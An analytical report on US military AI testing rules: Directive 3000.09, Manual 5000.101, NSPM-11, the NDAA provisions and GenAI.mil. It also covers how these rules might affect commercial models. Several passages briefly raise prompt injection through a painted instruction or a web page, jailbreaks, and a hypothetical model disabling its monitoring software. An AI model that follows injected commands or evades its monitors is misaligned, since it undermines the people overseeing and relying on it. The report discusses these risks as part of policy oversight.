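Several types of weapon are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or uncrewed craft, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. For bases and crewed craft, the exemption covers defense against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt. The Pentagon's purchasing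 guidance is supposed to require officials to record why a weapon qualifies for an exemption. A company that sells a supervised gun for shooting down drones over an airfield may therefore never need the three officials' review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers the review and its approvals but not the directive's section on testing, so on a strict reading, a weapon that gets a waiver must still be tested. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a provision on these waivers among the notable AI provisions of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the provision gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify Congress's defense committees of each waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last. The notice may have a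 classified annex, so the public might not learn much from it. The review may be rare, since a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one.

These requirements may change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version by early December, so suppliers were still working from the January 2023 text. The memorandum gives little indication of what the revision will contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, but also for removing barriers to rapid deployment.

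Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the timetable a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth what would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. A rushed weapon might fire on American or allied troops. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also warned that an adversary might deliberately cause such an accident, because a host country could respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego asked about targeting recommendations from AI decision-support software too, where the current directive is least clear. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update rather than a complete rewrite.

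Congress may put some of the policy into law, and a defense secretary could not rewrite a law in 90 days. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would codify the review process and add criteria for testing. According to Liang, the bill would require weapons to have a way for operators to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Makers would have to design for those records from the start, because record-keeping is hard to add to a finished system. The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures and near misses. The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon, and the two chambers had not passed a final bill by early December.

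### The testing manual and the guidebooks

Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI, is also mandatory for the Pentagon's own organizations. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train frontier models and some drone controllers, so the manual leaves out important techniques that both groups of dual-use suppliers rely on.

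For the AI it covers, the Department of Defense's manual distinguishes four sets of data. For the vehicle finder, the company trains its program on one set of photographs and adjusts the settings with another. Developers and testers share a third set so that both measure the trained program in the same way. Government testers keep a fourth set hidden from the company and include things it may not have prepared for, such as smoke, snow or an unfamiliar truck. The company can't predict from a high score on the shared photographs how the program will do on the hidden ones.

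The manual also requires testers to make the most of all relevant data, including data from contractors' own tests, when they judge whether a system works. A company's results can thus support the government's tests, but under the written rules they cannot replace the hidden data. If commercial tests do replace military ones, as some fear, it will be because officials departed from the manual or bought something outside its scope.

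Some of the required paperwork would be familiar to a supplier. Each test strategy must include model cards, which are short documents on what a model can do, where it fails and how it scored, and data cards, which do the same for a dataset. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in 2019, and AI companies were publishing them well before the manual took effect in December 2024. Because the military adopted this practice from civilians, a company's publishing a model card after winning a defense contract is not evidence that defense rules shaped its commercial work.

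Testers can also ask for more than companies are used to sharing. Besides the training data and model details that companies guard, testers can seek access to the developer's computing environment and version-control system, its evidence on safety and on hardware and software security, and emulations that let them run the product without the real equipment. Testers need enough detail to check the company's own performance figures.

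The company owes testers this material only if the contract provides for it, so under the manual, testers work with the program manager to "inform" the contract. If the manager signs without asking for the data, asking later costs more because the company knows the program already depends on its product.

The Pentagon's two guidebooks on developmental testing, published in 2025, are advice that creates no duty for companies, and a program office can follow a guidebook in part. The guidebook for autonomous systems is separate from the one for AI because a machine that acts in the world is harder to test than one that labels pictures. The vehicle finder gives one answer for each photograph, while an autonomous drone makes a long series of choices that each affect what it encounters next. If it turns left to avoid a tree, it may face a power line that it would not have encountered by turning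 right. Testers can't try every path, so they run many flights in simulation and use a smaller number of real flights to check that the simulation is accurate.

Engineers can also limit the damage from paths they never tried. With runtime assurance, a learned controller flies the drone while a much simpler program monitors it. If the drone is about to leave the permitted area, the simpler program takes over and brings it back. Testers can verify this program thoroughly, even though they cannot fully predict what the learned controller will do. A power company that inspects lines near a town would value this safeguard as much as the Army does.

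A guidebook can become binding if a contracting officer copies part of it into a contract. Even without that, it may influence a company that hopes for Army orders. The company can build its drone to follow the guidebook, much as Goussac and Boulanin hope suppliers will do with published expectations. But this is a business decision, which the company can reverse when the Army loses interest.

### The Responsible AI Toolkit

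CDAO's toolkit is voluntary for Pentagon project teams. Its central assessment, SHIELD, has six activities: setting the project's foundations, turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, improving the system, evaluating it, logging decisions and monitoring it in use. The 2024 generative AI version extends the approach to models that produce text, images or code. These models fail in ways that the vehicle finder does not, such as inventing facts or following instructions hidden in a document.

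Suppose the Navy wants a language model assistant to draft maintenance reports for ship engines. Its team would first write down what the assistant is for, who answers for its errors and what it must not do, such as declare an engine safe to run. The team would also ask the supplier which uses the model is and isn't suited to. It might turn "reliable," one of the Pentagon's five ethical principles, into a requirement that the assistant invent no more than one part number per 1,000 reports. The team would then want the supplier's existing results on invented facts, a way to trace each statement in a report to its source, and permission to run its own tests.

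The later activities would continue as long as the Navy used the assistant. The supplier might have to give notice before changing the model, keep a record of versions, provide logs and name someone to receive complaints about faults. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented for this example. A real team would have to choose its own, so a supplier dealing with several teams could face a different standard from each.

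A team can skip the toolkit without breaking a rule. Manual 5000.101 indirectly supports its use, because it requires the test strategy to document how a system meets the five ethical principles and refers testers to the toolkit for details. Directive 3000.09 also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the principles. A team could meet either requirement without the toolkit. The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, so the generative AI version of the toolkit has even less support.

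The toolkit's position weakened in January 2026, when Hegseth's AI strategy ordered CDAO to align existing AI guidance with the new priorities, including the "any lawful use" term. Liang reads the order as implying that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. The order did not itself repeal the toolkit, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced which parts remain current. CDAO could also rewrite the toolkit without anyone amending the manual that depends on it.

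NSPM-11 adds to the uncertainty because its list of qualities differs from the Pentagon's five principles. The White House wants AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, while the Pentagon's principles are responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is close to "controllable," but "equitable," which concerns unintended bias, has no direct equivalent on the new list. If a company had built its records around the five principles, most of those records would still be useful, but the company couldn't be sure that the next program office would ask for them.

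### Rules aimed at suppliers

The October 2026 memo on "unbiased AI" comes closer to regulating companies, because it covers what they must put in their bids and contracts. John Tenaglia, head of the Pentagon's contracting policy office, issued it on October 20 to carry out Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI." *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the order requires language models bought by federal agencies to meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

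Tenaglia's memo came with three templates. One lets the program office choose how much transparency it needs, another lists the documents bidders must provide, and the third supplies contract wording. Compliance with the White House principles is mandatory, but program offices may adapt the language to the purchase and its risks. Under the memo, companies closer to the original developer are expected to provide more information, because a company that sells another developer's model may know less about how it works.

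The memo builds on *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from OMB, the White House budget office, that applies across federal agencies. Agencies must include the requirements in new purchases of language models. They should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, before using any option to extend those contracts. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises vendors to review the new clauses carefully because a company that fails to comply could lose its contract.

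These rules could affect a civilian chatbot, since a model that invents fewer facts for a supply officer will probably invent fewer for a student. But they require documents more than tests, and many developers already publish model cards and usage policies that would meet part of the requirement. The principles also don't address whether the model works in a particular mission or could help someone make a weapon. If a company did change its civilian model in response, the Pentagon would be only partly responsible, because the same requirement applies to sales to civilian agencies.

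Congress included several AI provisions in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 required the Pentagon to write a security and governance policy for all its AI and machine learning systems within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. According to the legislation-tracking service Legis1, the policy must cover data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorized access and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards).

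Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI and apply them to contractors through its purchasing rules, in addition to the cybersecurity certification that many defense suppliers already need. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists model theft and poisoned training data among the threats, and expects vendors to respond by designing for security from the start. That is plausible when the civilian and military versions share a model, because securing the file that contains its trained parameters protects both. A company would want that protection anyway, to keep competitors from stealing its most valuable asset.

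Under section 1532, the Pentagon may not buy or use AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or other covered developers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case, for example for research or counterterrorism. An American company that built its product on a DeepSeek model would have to replace the model or give up the sale.

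Section 1533 may matter most for testing in the long run. It requires a team from several Pentagon offices to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2026 as the deadline for forming the team and June 2027 for the framework, which must include standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. CDAO leads the team. The team must assess major AI systems by 2028 and disbands by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*.

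Unlike Manual 5000.101, the framework covers AI models in general, so it could fill the gap around generative AI. But AGORA classifies section 1533 as applying mainly to government. Even a strict framework would affect a supplier only if officials assessed its model or wrote the standards into its contract. The Pentagon is not required to have a framework until June 2027.

NSPM-11 could also cause military and civilian products to diverge. It requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Companies often update civilian chatbots, so a supplier could seek approval for each material change to the military version, or it could leave that version unchanged while updating the civilian one. If it left the military version unchanged, tests of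 that version would reveal less and less about the product the public uses. The Pentagon's order to deploy new frontier models within 30 days counters this by narrowing the gap between versions.

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, a Senate bill from Jim Banks, Republican of Indiana, and Kirsten Gillibrand, Democrat of New York, would go furthest in regulating the companies themselves, but it is only a proposal. If it became law, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 8, 2026). The Pentagon would also have to produce voluntary guidance.

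Covered companies would have to report their security practices, who has access to a model's trained parameters, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours of discovering it. For a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model, they would have seven days after learning that the problem was material.

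A company's engineers might find that a model has been disabling the software that monitors it, then spend two weeks working out whether this is a harmless bug. If they conclude that it is material, the seven-day reporting period starts only then, so a company that investigates slowly could report late without breaking the rule. Theft of the parameters would leave less room for delay because the 72-hour deadline is counted from discovery.

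The duties would apply to the company's model rather than to the military's use of it. If the public and military versions shared an underlying model, a report about one would often concern the other. A company might need a better system for recording incidents, and it would have little reason to build one for military customers alone. Among the written rules, this is the clearest way that military requirements could affect commercial AI, but the bill would require companies to report problems, not to test for them. As Vincent describes the bill, a company that looked less hard for bad behavior would have less to report, unless the Pentagon's regulations prevented this.

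The threshold would cover all four of the $200 million awards of July 2025 if it referred to contract ceilings, but it might cover none of them for some time if it referred to actual spending.

### The British approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence has one mandatory policy for much of what the Pentagon spreads across several documents. The ministry published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024, and it covers AI across defense, from weapons to office software. The main parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess the ethical risks of what they build or buy. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

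A British team buying a chatbot to draft reports would therefore have to follow JSP 936, though the assessment might be short. If an American team bought the same chatbot, Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 would not apply, and the toolkit would be optional. However, JSP 936 mainly directs the ministry's own staff, and the American documents have the same limitation. A company has to provide test evidence for the assessment when its contract requires it.

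### One model, two jobs

Suppose a company sells a language model to the public. The Army uses one copy to draft supply reports, and a drone maker installs another in an armed drone. A separate image detector on the drone spots vehicles. The language model compares the vehicles with the commander's written orders, chooses which to attack and launches the attack without asking an operator.

| Rule | Drafting reports | Choosing targets |
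|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Does not apply, because the system is not a weapon | Testing is mandatory, with senior review unless officials waive it |
| Manual 5000.101 | Does not apply to generative AI | Covers the image detector but not the language model |
| Guidebook for autonomous systems | Not relevant | Advice for the drone's testers |
| Responsible AI Toolkit | Voluntary | Voluntary, but officials must check the weapon against the ethical principles |
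| October 2026 memo | Supplier documents how the model meets the two principles | May depend on an exception for national security systems |
| Section 1512 security policy | Applies | Applies |
| Section 1533 framework | Due by June 2027 | Due by June 2027 |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill, if enacted | Depends on the size of the company's contracts | Depends on the size of the company's contracts |

The entry for the October memo is uncertain because Trump's order told the budget office to allow exceptions, where appropriate, for language models in national security systems, a legal category that includes computers built into weapons.

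The armed drone faces far stricter rules, but they leave a gap in how to test its most unusual part, the language model. Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of the whole weapon, including the model, but the manual with the most detailed instructions for operational testing excludes it. Testers would have to work out for themselves how to check whether the model correctly interprets an order to "destroy supply trucks but spare medical vehicles" when it sees a truck carrying both ammunition and wounded soldiers. They would also want to test how the model responds if the enemy paints a false instruction on a truck's roof and the drone's camera picks it up.

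The company that made the language model might take little part in the testing. Its customer is the drone maker, which has the contract with the Pentagon. Unless the drone maker's agreement with the developer gives government testers access to training data or test records, they may have to treat the model as a sealed component. The results would mostly concern trucks, orders and camouflage, so the developer would have little use for them in its public chatbot. The painted instruction is an exception, because commands hidden in a web page or a photograph can trick civilian chatbots in a similar way.

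Small changes to the drone would also change which rules apply. If an operator had to pick each vehicle from the model's ranked list, the weapon would be semi-autonomous. It would still need testing but no longer need senior review. If the drone maker then moved the ranking software to an analyst's laptop, officials might decide that the software was not part of a weapon system. Directive 3000.09 would then not apply to it, even though the model could still rank the wrong truck first.

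## Whether commercial models are tested before the military uses them

A testing rule can change what a supplier does only if someone applies it. The strictest check in the Pentagon's AI rules is the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, but the reviewing officials seem to have had nothing to review for more than six years after the policy began in November 2012. A Pentagon spokesperson indicated this in 2019. The Congressional Research Service reported the same year that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, because the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty restricting such weapons, cited both statements in its analysis of the directive's 2023 revision.

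It is less clear what has happened in the years since. At a briefing on January 30, 2023, a Pentagon official told civil society groups that his colleagues were "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the directive, but would not discuss individual systems. It is unclear whether any weapon has gone through review since then.

Officials could have followed the rule and still held no reviews by 2019, because the directive's exemptions let the Pentagon buy a lot of AI for its weapons without one. But no company had needed to help prepare a file for the reviewing officials by then, so any influence on suppliers must have come from anticipating a review. For example, a drone maker might have left the choice of target to an operator to avoid one. Even that would be hard to plan for, since Human Rights Watch found it unclear who decides whether a weapon needs review.

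### What auditors found

In June 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and that the military services had none of their own. The Pentagon agreed to write guidance and planned to publish an instruction by September 2024. GAO's page lists all four of its recommendations as open, but this may be out of date because the updates there describe plans from 2023 and early 2024.

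*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) argues that the services still lack a common approach to testing. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, writes that each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, including sample sizes, statistical methods and the kinds of attack that testers should try. If the Air Force approved a program that predicts aircraft engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not have to accept the Air Force's results or even read them. A supplier may therefore have no single defense standard to apply to its civilian product.

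GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Four were Pentagon purchases, which GAO picked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, too few to represent the whole list. One of the four was Maven, at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Officials there said that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. The officials then found that they couldn't hold vendors accountable for the software delivered each week.

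Maven's managers learned from this. They were adding performance requirements for models before awarding follow-on contracts, and they used small contracts to try out several vendors' products before making larger purchases. So the program did test commercial AI, but this testing was on the image-recognition side of Maven, which the Pentagon's testing methods fit best, and officials had to work out the contract terms largely on their own.

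Other buyers may have to do the same. Officials at every agency GAO interviewed had trouble choosing test methods for AI, and NIST staff told GAO that well-defined, universal tests don't exist yet. Pentagon policy did not require anyone to record lessons from AI purchases, so an office buying a chatbot could easily repeat Maven's early mistake. The Pentagon agreed to change the policy.

### The January 2026 strategy

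On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He ordered CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI vendors so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The Pentagon may still use older models, but a company that can deliver at once has an advantage over one that asks the military to wait for more tests. The only other primary criterion is a model's "objectivity," and CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks for it. Accuracy and reliability in a mission are not primary criteria, although a program office could add them.

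Thirty days is short by Pentagon standards. Courtney writes that security authorization alone routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he examined. Army approval for an office network doesn't cover field equipment, which needs a separate assessment. The Pentagon could save time by having one service accept another's approval, which need not weaken any test of what the model does.

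Mission testing is harder to do quickly. Testers would have to obtain the model, prepare questions the company has never seen, find analysts to use it under realistic conditions and review the results. If the company gave them access before the public release, they might manage a basic check in time. Otherwise, the easiest substitute would be the tests the company had already run for its civilian launch, the "rent-a-bench" outcome that critics fear.

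Critics quote Hegseth's order on "blockers" more than any other part of the strategy, but its wording is ambiguous. He told the Pentagon to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes data sharing, security authorizations, hiring, and test and evaluation. Literally, this means removing whatever gets in the way of testing, such as a long wait for a test range. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," which suggests that testing policies are themselves among the obstacles. A speech Hegseth gave that month doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he said barriers to testing and contracting were "now treated as operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers." Most critics take him to mean less testing, which is the more natural reading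 given the strategy's emphasis on speed elsewhere.

The strategy also set up the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements" and send other problems to more senior officials, but it can't waive a law. For example, it can't excuse a major weapon program from the operational testing that Congress requires before full-rate production, or cancel the AI security policy or the assessment framework that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 defense act.

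This limit protects commercial AI much less, because most of the testing rules that might apply to it are Pentagon policy. The board could presumably waive Manual 5000.101. Its power over Directive 3000.09 is less certain, since the directive has its own waiver clause and Hegseth didn't explain how the board's power fits with it. The manual doesn't cover chatbots, so the board may have no testing rule to waive for them.

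No specific waiver of a testing requirement seems to have become public. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has removed many non-statutory barriers over 18 months, so the board may well have granted many waivers. But letting the Navy accept the Air Force's security paperwork is very different from canceling an operational test, and outsiders can't tell how many waivers of each kind there have been.

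Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" covers a wide range of uses. The strategy's seven "pace-setting projects" include GenAI.mil, where a mistake may result in a badly written memo, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth did not say how imperfect a model may be or set a stricter standard for the more dangerous projects.

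He did say that CDAO should measure how fast projects deploy AI, how quickly they complete a cycle of operations, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and mission effect. CDAO could define mission effect to include errors, but a model that was often wrong would score just as well on the other three measures, as long as it arrived quickly and people kept using it.

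### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The Pentagon had already cut the staff who oversee operational testing. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote Manual 5000.101, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

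Accounts differ on how large the office was before the cuts. Military Times reported a staff of 94, including 82 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gave GAO's figure of 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. The authorized civilian positions listed by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. That total fell to 30 in June 2025 and rose to 45 by January 2026.

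Its list of programs to oversee also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Staff reductions were one cause, but Breaking Defense reported that some programs had also been canceled or merged with others, and that officials had decided some no longer needed oversight.

The military services run most operational tests themselves, so losing most of this office's civilians reduced independent scrutiny of the tests rather than stopping most of them. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, including some in fields they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. One of those fields was electronic warfare, a serious gap because jamming is one of the main threats to drones. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. The judgments about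 risk come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, but GAO agreed that the office's capacity had fallen.

The fastest purchases may get the least scrutiny. The Pentagon uses a route called the middle tier of acquisition to prototype and field systems quickly. As of February 2026, only 15 of about 110 such efforts were on the Pentagon testing office's oversight list, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees released by Senator Warren's office (2026). Staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the route to avoid some operational tests.

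Congress ordered the office to report on the cuts' effects within 60 days of the 2026 spending law passing, but the office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress also told the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. In their August letter urging Hegseth to reverse the cuts, the lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify them.

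They also reported that by July 31 the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Those reports described test results for major weapons, including faults. Because less of the testing record is now public, the lack of a published result is even weaker evidence that no test took place.

The effect of the cuts on commercial AI depends on the product. A chatbot that drafts memos would probably never have been on a list of weapon programs, so its supplier may not notice them. The maker of an armed drone or combat vehicle software is more likely to deal with an overstretched test officer who accepts an argument that a specialist would have questioned.

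### NSPM-11's promise of assurance

The testing requirement in the White House's June 2026 memorandum is broader than the one in the Pentagon's own manual. The memorandum requires "rigorous security and functionality measures," including testing and evaluation, for AI systems across the national security agencies, and it does not exclude generative AI. Some of its definitions could also help testers. For example, it defines robustness to include maintaining a level of performance outside the conditions the system was built for. Under that definition, testers could try the vehicle finder in heavy snow even if the company had promised results only in clear weather.

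The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), were responsible for turning these definitions into tests. They had 120 days, until about October 3, 2026, to submit draft standardized methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation to two White House officials, who would review them before publication "where appropriate." It is unclear whether they met that deadline or have published any of the methods, which could exist but remain classified.

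Secrecy would limit how much military testing methods influence civilian products. Only suppliers with cleared staff can learn a classified method, and those staff might not be free to describe it to colleagues who work on the public version. A published method can reach even a company that has never sold to the military, as NIST's framework did.

The memorandum also called for a test range for AI in national security, as part of a plan for computing facilities that was due in early September. Testers would share the range to run models on realistic missions, with secure computers and data that no single program office could afford. But the White House made it "subject to the availability of appropriations," and it is unclear whether Congress has provided any money.

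Nguyen and Horowitz, who are sympathetic to the memorandum, write that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it," and they expect agencies to build independent evaluation, benchmarks and a dedicated range. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum provided no office or money for this. Their objection is slightly too harsh, since named officials had to write the test methods. But they are right about the work that comes afterward, because without staff and money an agency could adopt a good test method and never run it.

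One part of the memorandum could directly affect civilian models. It told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies, through the NSA's AI Security Center, to protect the companies' technology. These partnerships can include joint red-team exercises. If a government team found a way to steal a model or copy it through its answers, the company would want to fix the public version too. Companies can decline to take part, so such a fix would come from cooperation rather than a defense requirement.

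### GenAI.mil

The best-documented check on the Pentagon's chatbot portal is the Impact Level 5 clearance, which concerns data security. There is much less public evidence about the models' accuracy.

The Pentagon doesn't always add models to the portal as fast as Hegseth wants. In January 2026, he announced that Grok would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month," according to Lopez, but it didn't arrive until August 31. The Pentagon has not explained the seven-month delay, which could be due to security testing, contract talks or technical trouble. The delay suggests that not every model goes straight from public release to military use, but it is not evidence of careful testing.

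The military version of ChatGPT is meant for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Vincent that staff could use it for repeatable tasks such as filling out travel forms. A useful mission test would have the model complete or summarize several hundred real forms and supply plans, and count its errors against answers that experts had prepared. The Pentagon may have run such a test, but in August it did not announce any results, who the testers were, what error rate they would accept or how far they relied on the companies' own tests.

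The General Services Administration runs a similar portal, USAi, for civilian agencies. Its officials told GAO that they were running a set of performance tests on leading models and repeating the tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justified their higher prices. They were also testing reliability before awarding multi-year contracts. So a government buyer can test commercial chatbots that change every few months, even without universal standards, and can tell the public that it does so.

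Such tests are more necessary because reliability varies so much with the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, and the models now on GenAI.mil are newer, so these rates don't show how often the current models make things up. The spread is still relevant, because a supply officer can't infer much from a model's good score on one kind of question about how it will do on another.

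### Models on classified networks

Much less is public about the models that eight companies may now provide on the most highly classified networks, where mistakes can kill people. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon did not add evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity to match when it expanded the list of companies in May 2026.

Their complaint is about capacity, and it doesn't establish that any of the eight companies' models went untested. Authorization to run on a network is also different from approval for a particular mission, so a program office might still test a model on its own classified data before analysts rely on it. It is not publicly clear which missions the eight agreements cover, whether they require tests, who would run the tests, or whether the companies must give testers information about training data. Some of this may be classified, and probably should be, because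 a list of a targeting model's weaknesses would help an enemy.

Before the May agreements, US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign in the war with Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry, who cite The Washington Post. No public document seems to describe a test of Claude in that role before the campaign. Such a test would need to measure how often the model ranked the wrong target near the top of the list and how often tired analysts noticed.

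The type of agreement may also make testing less visible. GAO describes the four July 2025 awards to frontier developers as other transaction agreements, and repeats an earlier finding that agencies risk reducing accountability and transparency when they use such agreements instead of ordinary contracts. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf noted that research and experimental contracts might not require testing or risk assessments. She thinks the four awards should have had them anyway, because CDAO said the models would address critical national security challenges.

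Khlaaf also said that the models had "clearly not been appropriately assessed." Her evidence was the Pentagon's enthusiasm for commercial use as a way to speed up adoption. That enthusiasm shows what officials wanted to emphasize, but the department may have run tests that it didn't publicize. An audit with access to classified records could establish whether testing came first by listing the dates of each model's first operational use and any independent test. The public GAO reports on AI purchases don't provide these dates for the frontier models.

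### Whether use in the field is a test

The Pentagon answers the charge that it skips testing by treating a model's first weeks in use as part of its evaluation. In the Department of War's strategy, Hegseth promised to measure success through "continuous field experimentation," which means giving AI to troops, collecting their feedback within days and sending out updates.

Auditors agree with part of this. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, calling for repeated rounds of testing and continuing input from users. Army officials likewise told GAO's AI auditors that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it doesn't suit AI. But GAO also wanted testers to help plan purchases from the beginning, while the Pentagon has been cutting the office that oversees testers. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected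 one. It had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

Field use can reveal problems that no laboratory would find, but only if users notice them. Suppose clerks use a chatbot to summarize 1,000 supply reports, and it leaves out an important shortage in 20 of them. Most clerks read only the summary, so they catch just two of the omissions. CDAO would then receive two complaints, and the error rate would appear to be 0.2% when it is actually 2%. A tester who compared a random sample of 200 summaries with the original reports would find about four omissions, which is enough to show that most errors were going unreported.

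Field use could count as a test if CDAO decided in advance what to measure, had someone check a sample of the model's work, and could withdraw a model that did badly. Hegseth ordered CDAO to write criteria for "robust experimentation," and these might include such checks. The Pentagon publicizes how many people use GenAI.mil each week, but that number can't replace the checks.

The projects that were supposed to prove the approach have also produced little public evidence. Hegseth wanted initial demonstrations from the pace-setting projects within six months, by July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. GenAI.mil was in use by then, so something had been delivered, but the Pentagon has not yet published a record of faults found and fixed.

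The critics have shown that the Pentagon set a deadline too short for most mission tests, let a board waive Pentagon testing rules and reduced independent oversight, but they haven't shown that it put any particular frontier model into use untested. Either way, a company has a clear reason to put its engineers on faster delivery and much less reason to have them build a new test that the military might never ask to see. The 30-day criterion is public, and a company that misses it could lose a sale, while the tests its model must pass for a given mission are mostly unpublished.

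## What happened to earlier defense standards

The Pentagon's AI testing rules are only a few years old, so older standards give a better idea of how far they will spread. ISO 9001, the international quality standard that civilian manufacturers use today, developed partly from a military specification for factory quality. The Pentagon's criteria for secure computers took a great deal of effort in the 1980s and 1990s, but few civilian customers wanted the more demanding features.

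### Quality management

After the Second World War, the US military had a separate specification for almost everything it bought, and inspectors checked deliveries against these specifications. In 1959 the Pentagon introduced MIL-Q-9858, which set requirements for how a company ran its factory, whatever the factory made. According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, officials wanted to examine a contractor's procedures closely so that they could inspect fewer of its products.

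To satisfy MIL-Q-9858, a company that made field radios might write down how it checked incoming parts, who could change a drawing, how often workers calibrated their meters and what they did with a faulty batch. A government representative could review these procedures and, according to the text reproduced in Document Center's *MIL-Q-9858*, reject the program "whenever the contractor's procedures do not accomplish their objectives." Because each company wrote its own procedures, a radio maker and a shipyard could both comply while working very differently.

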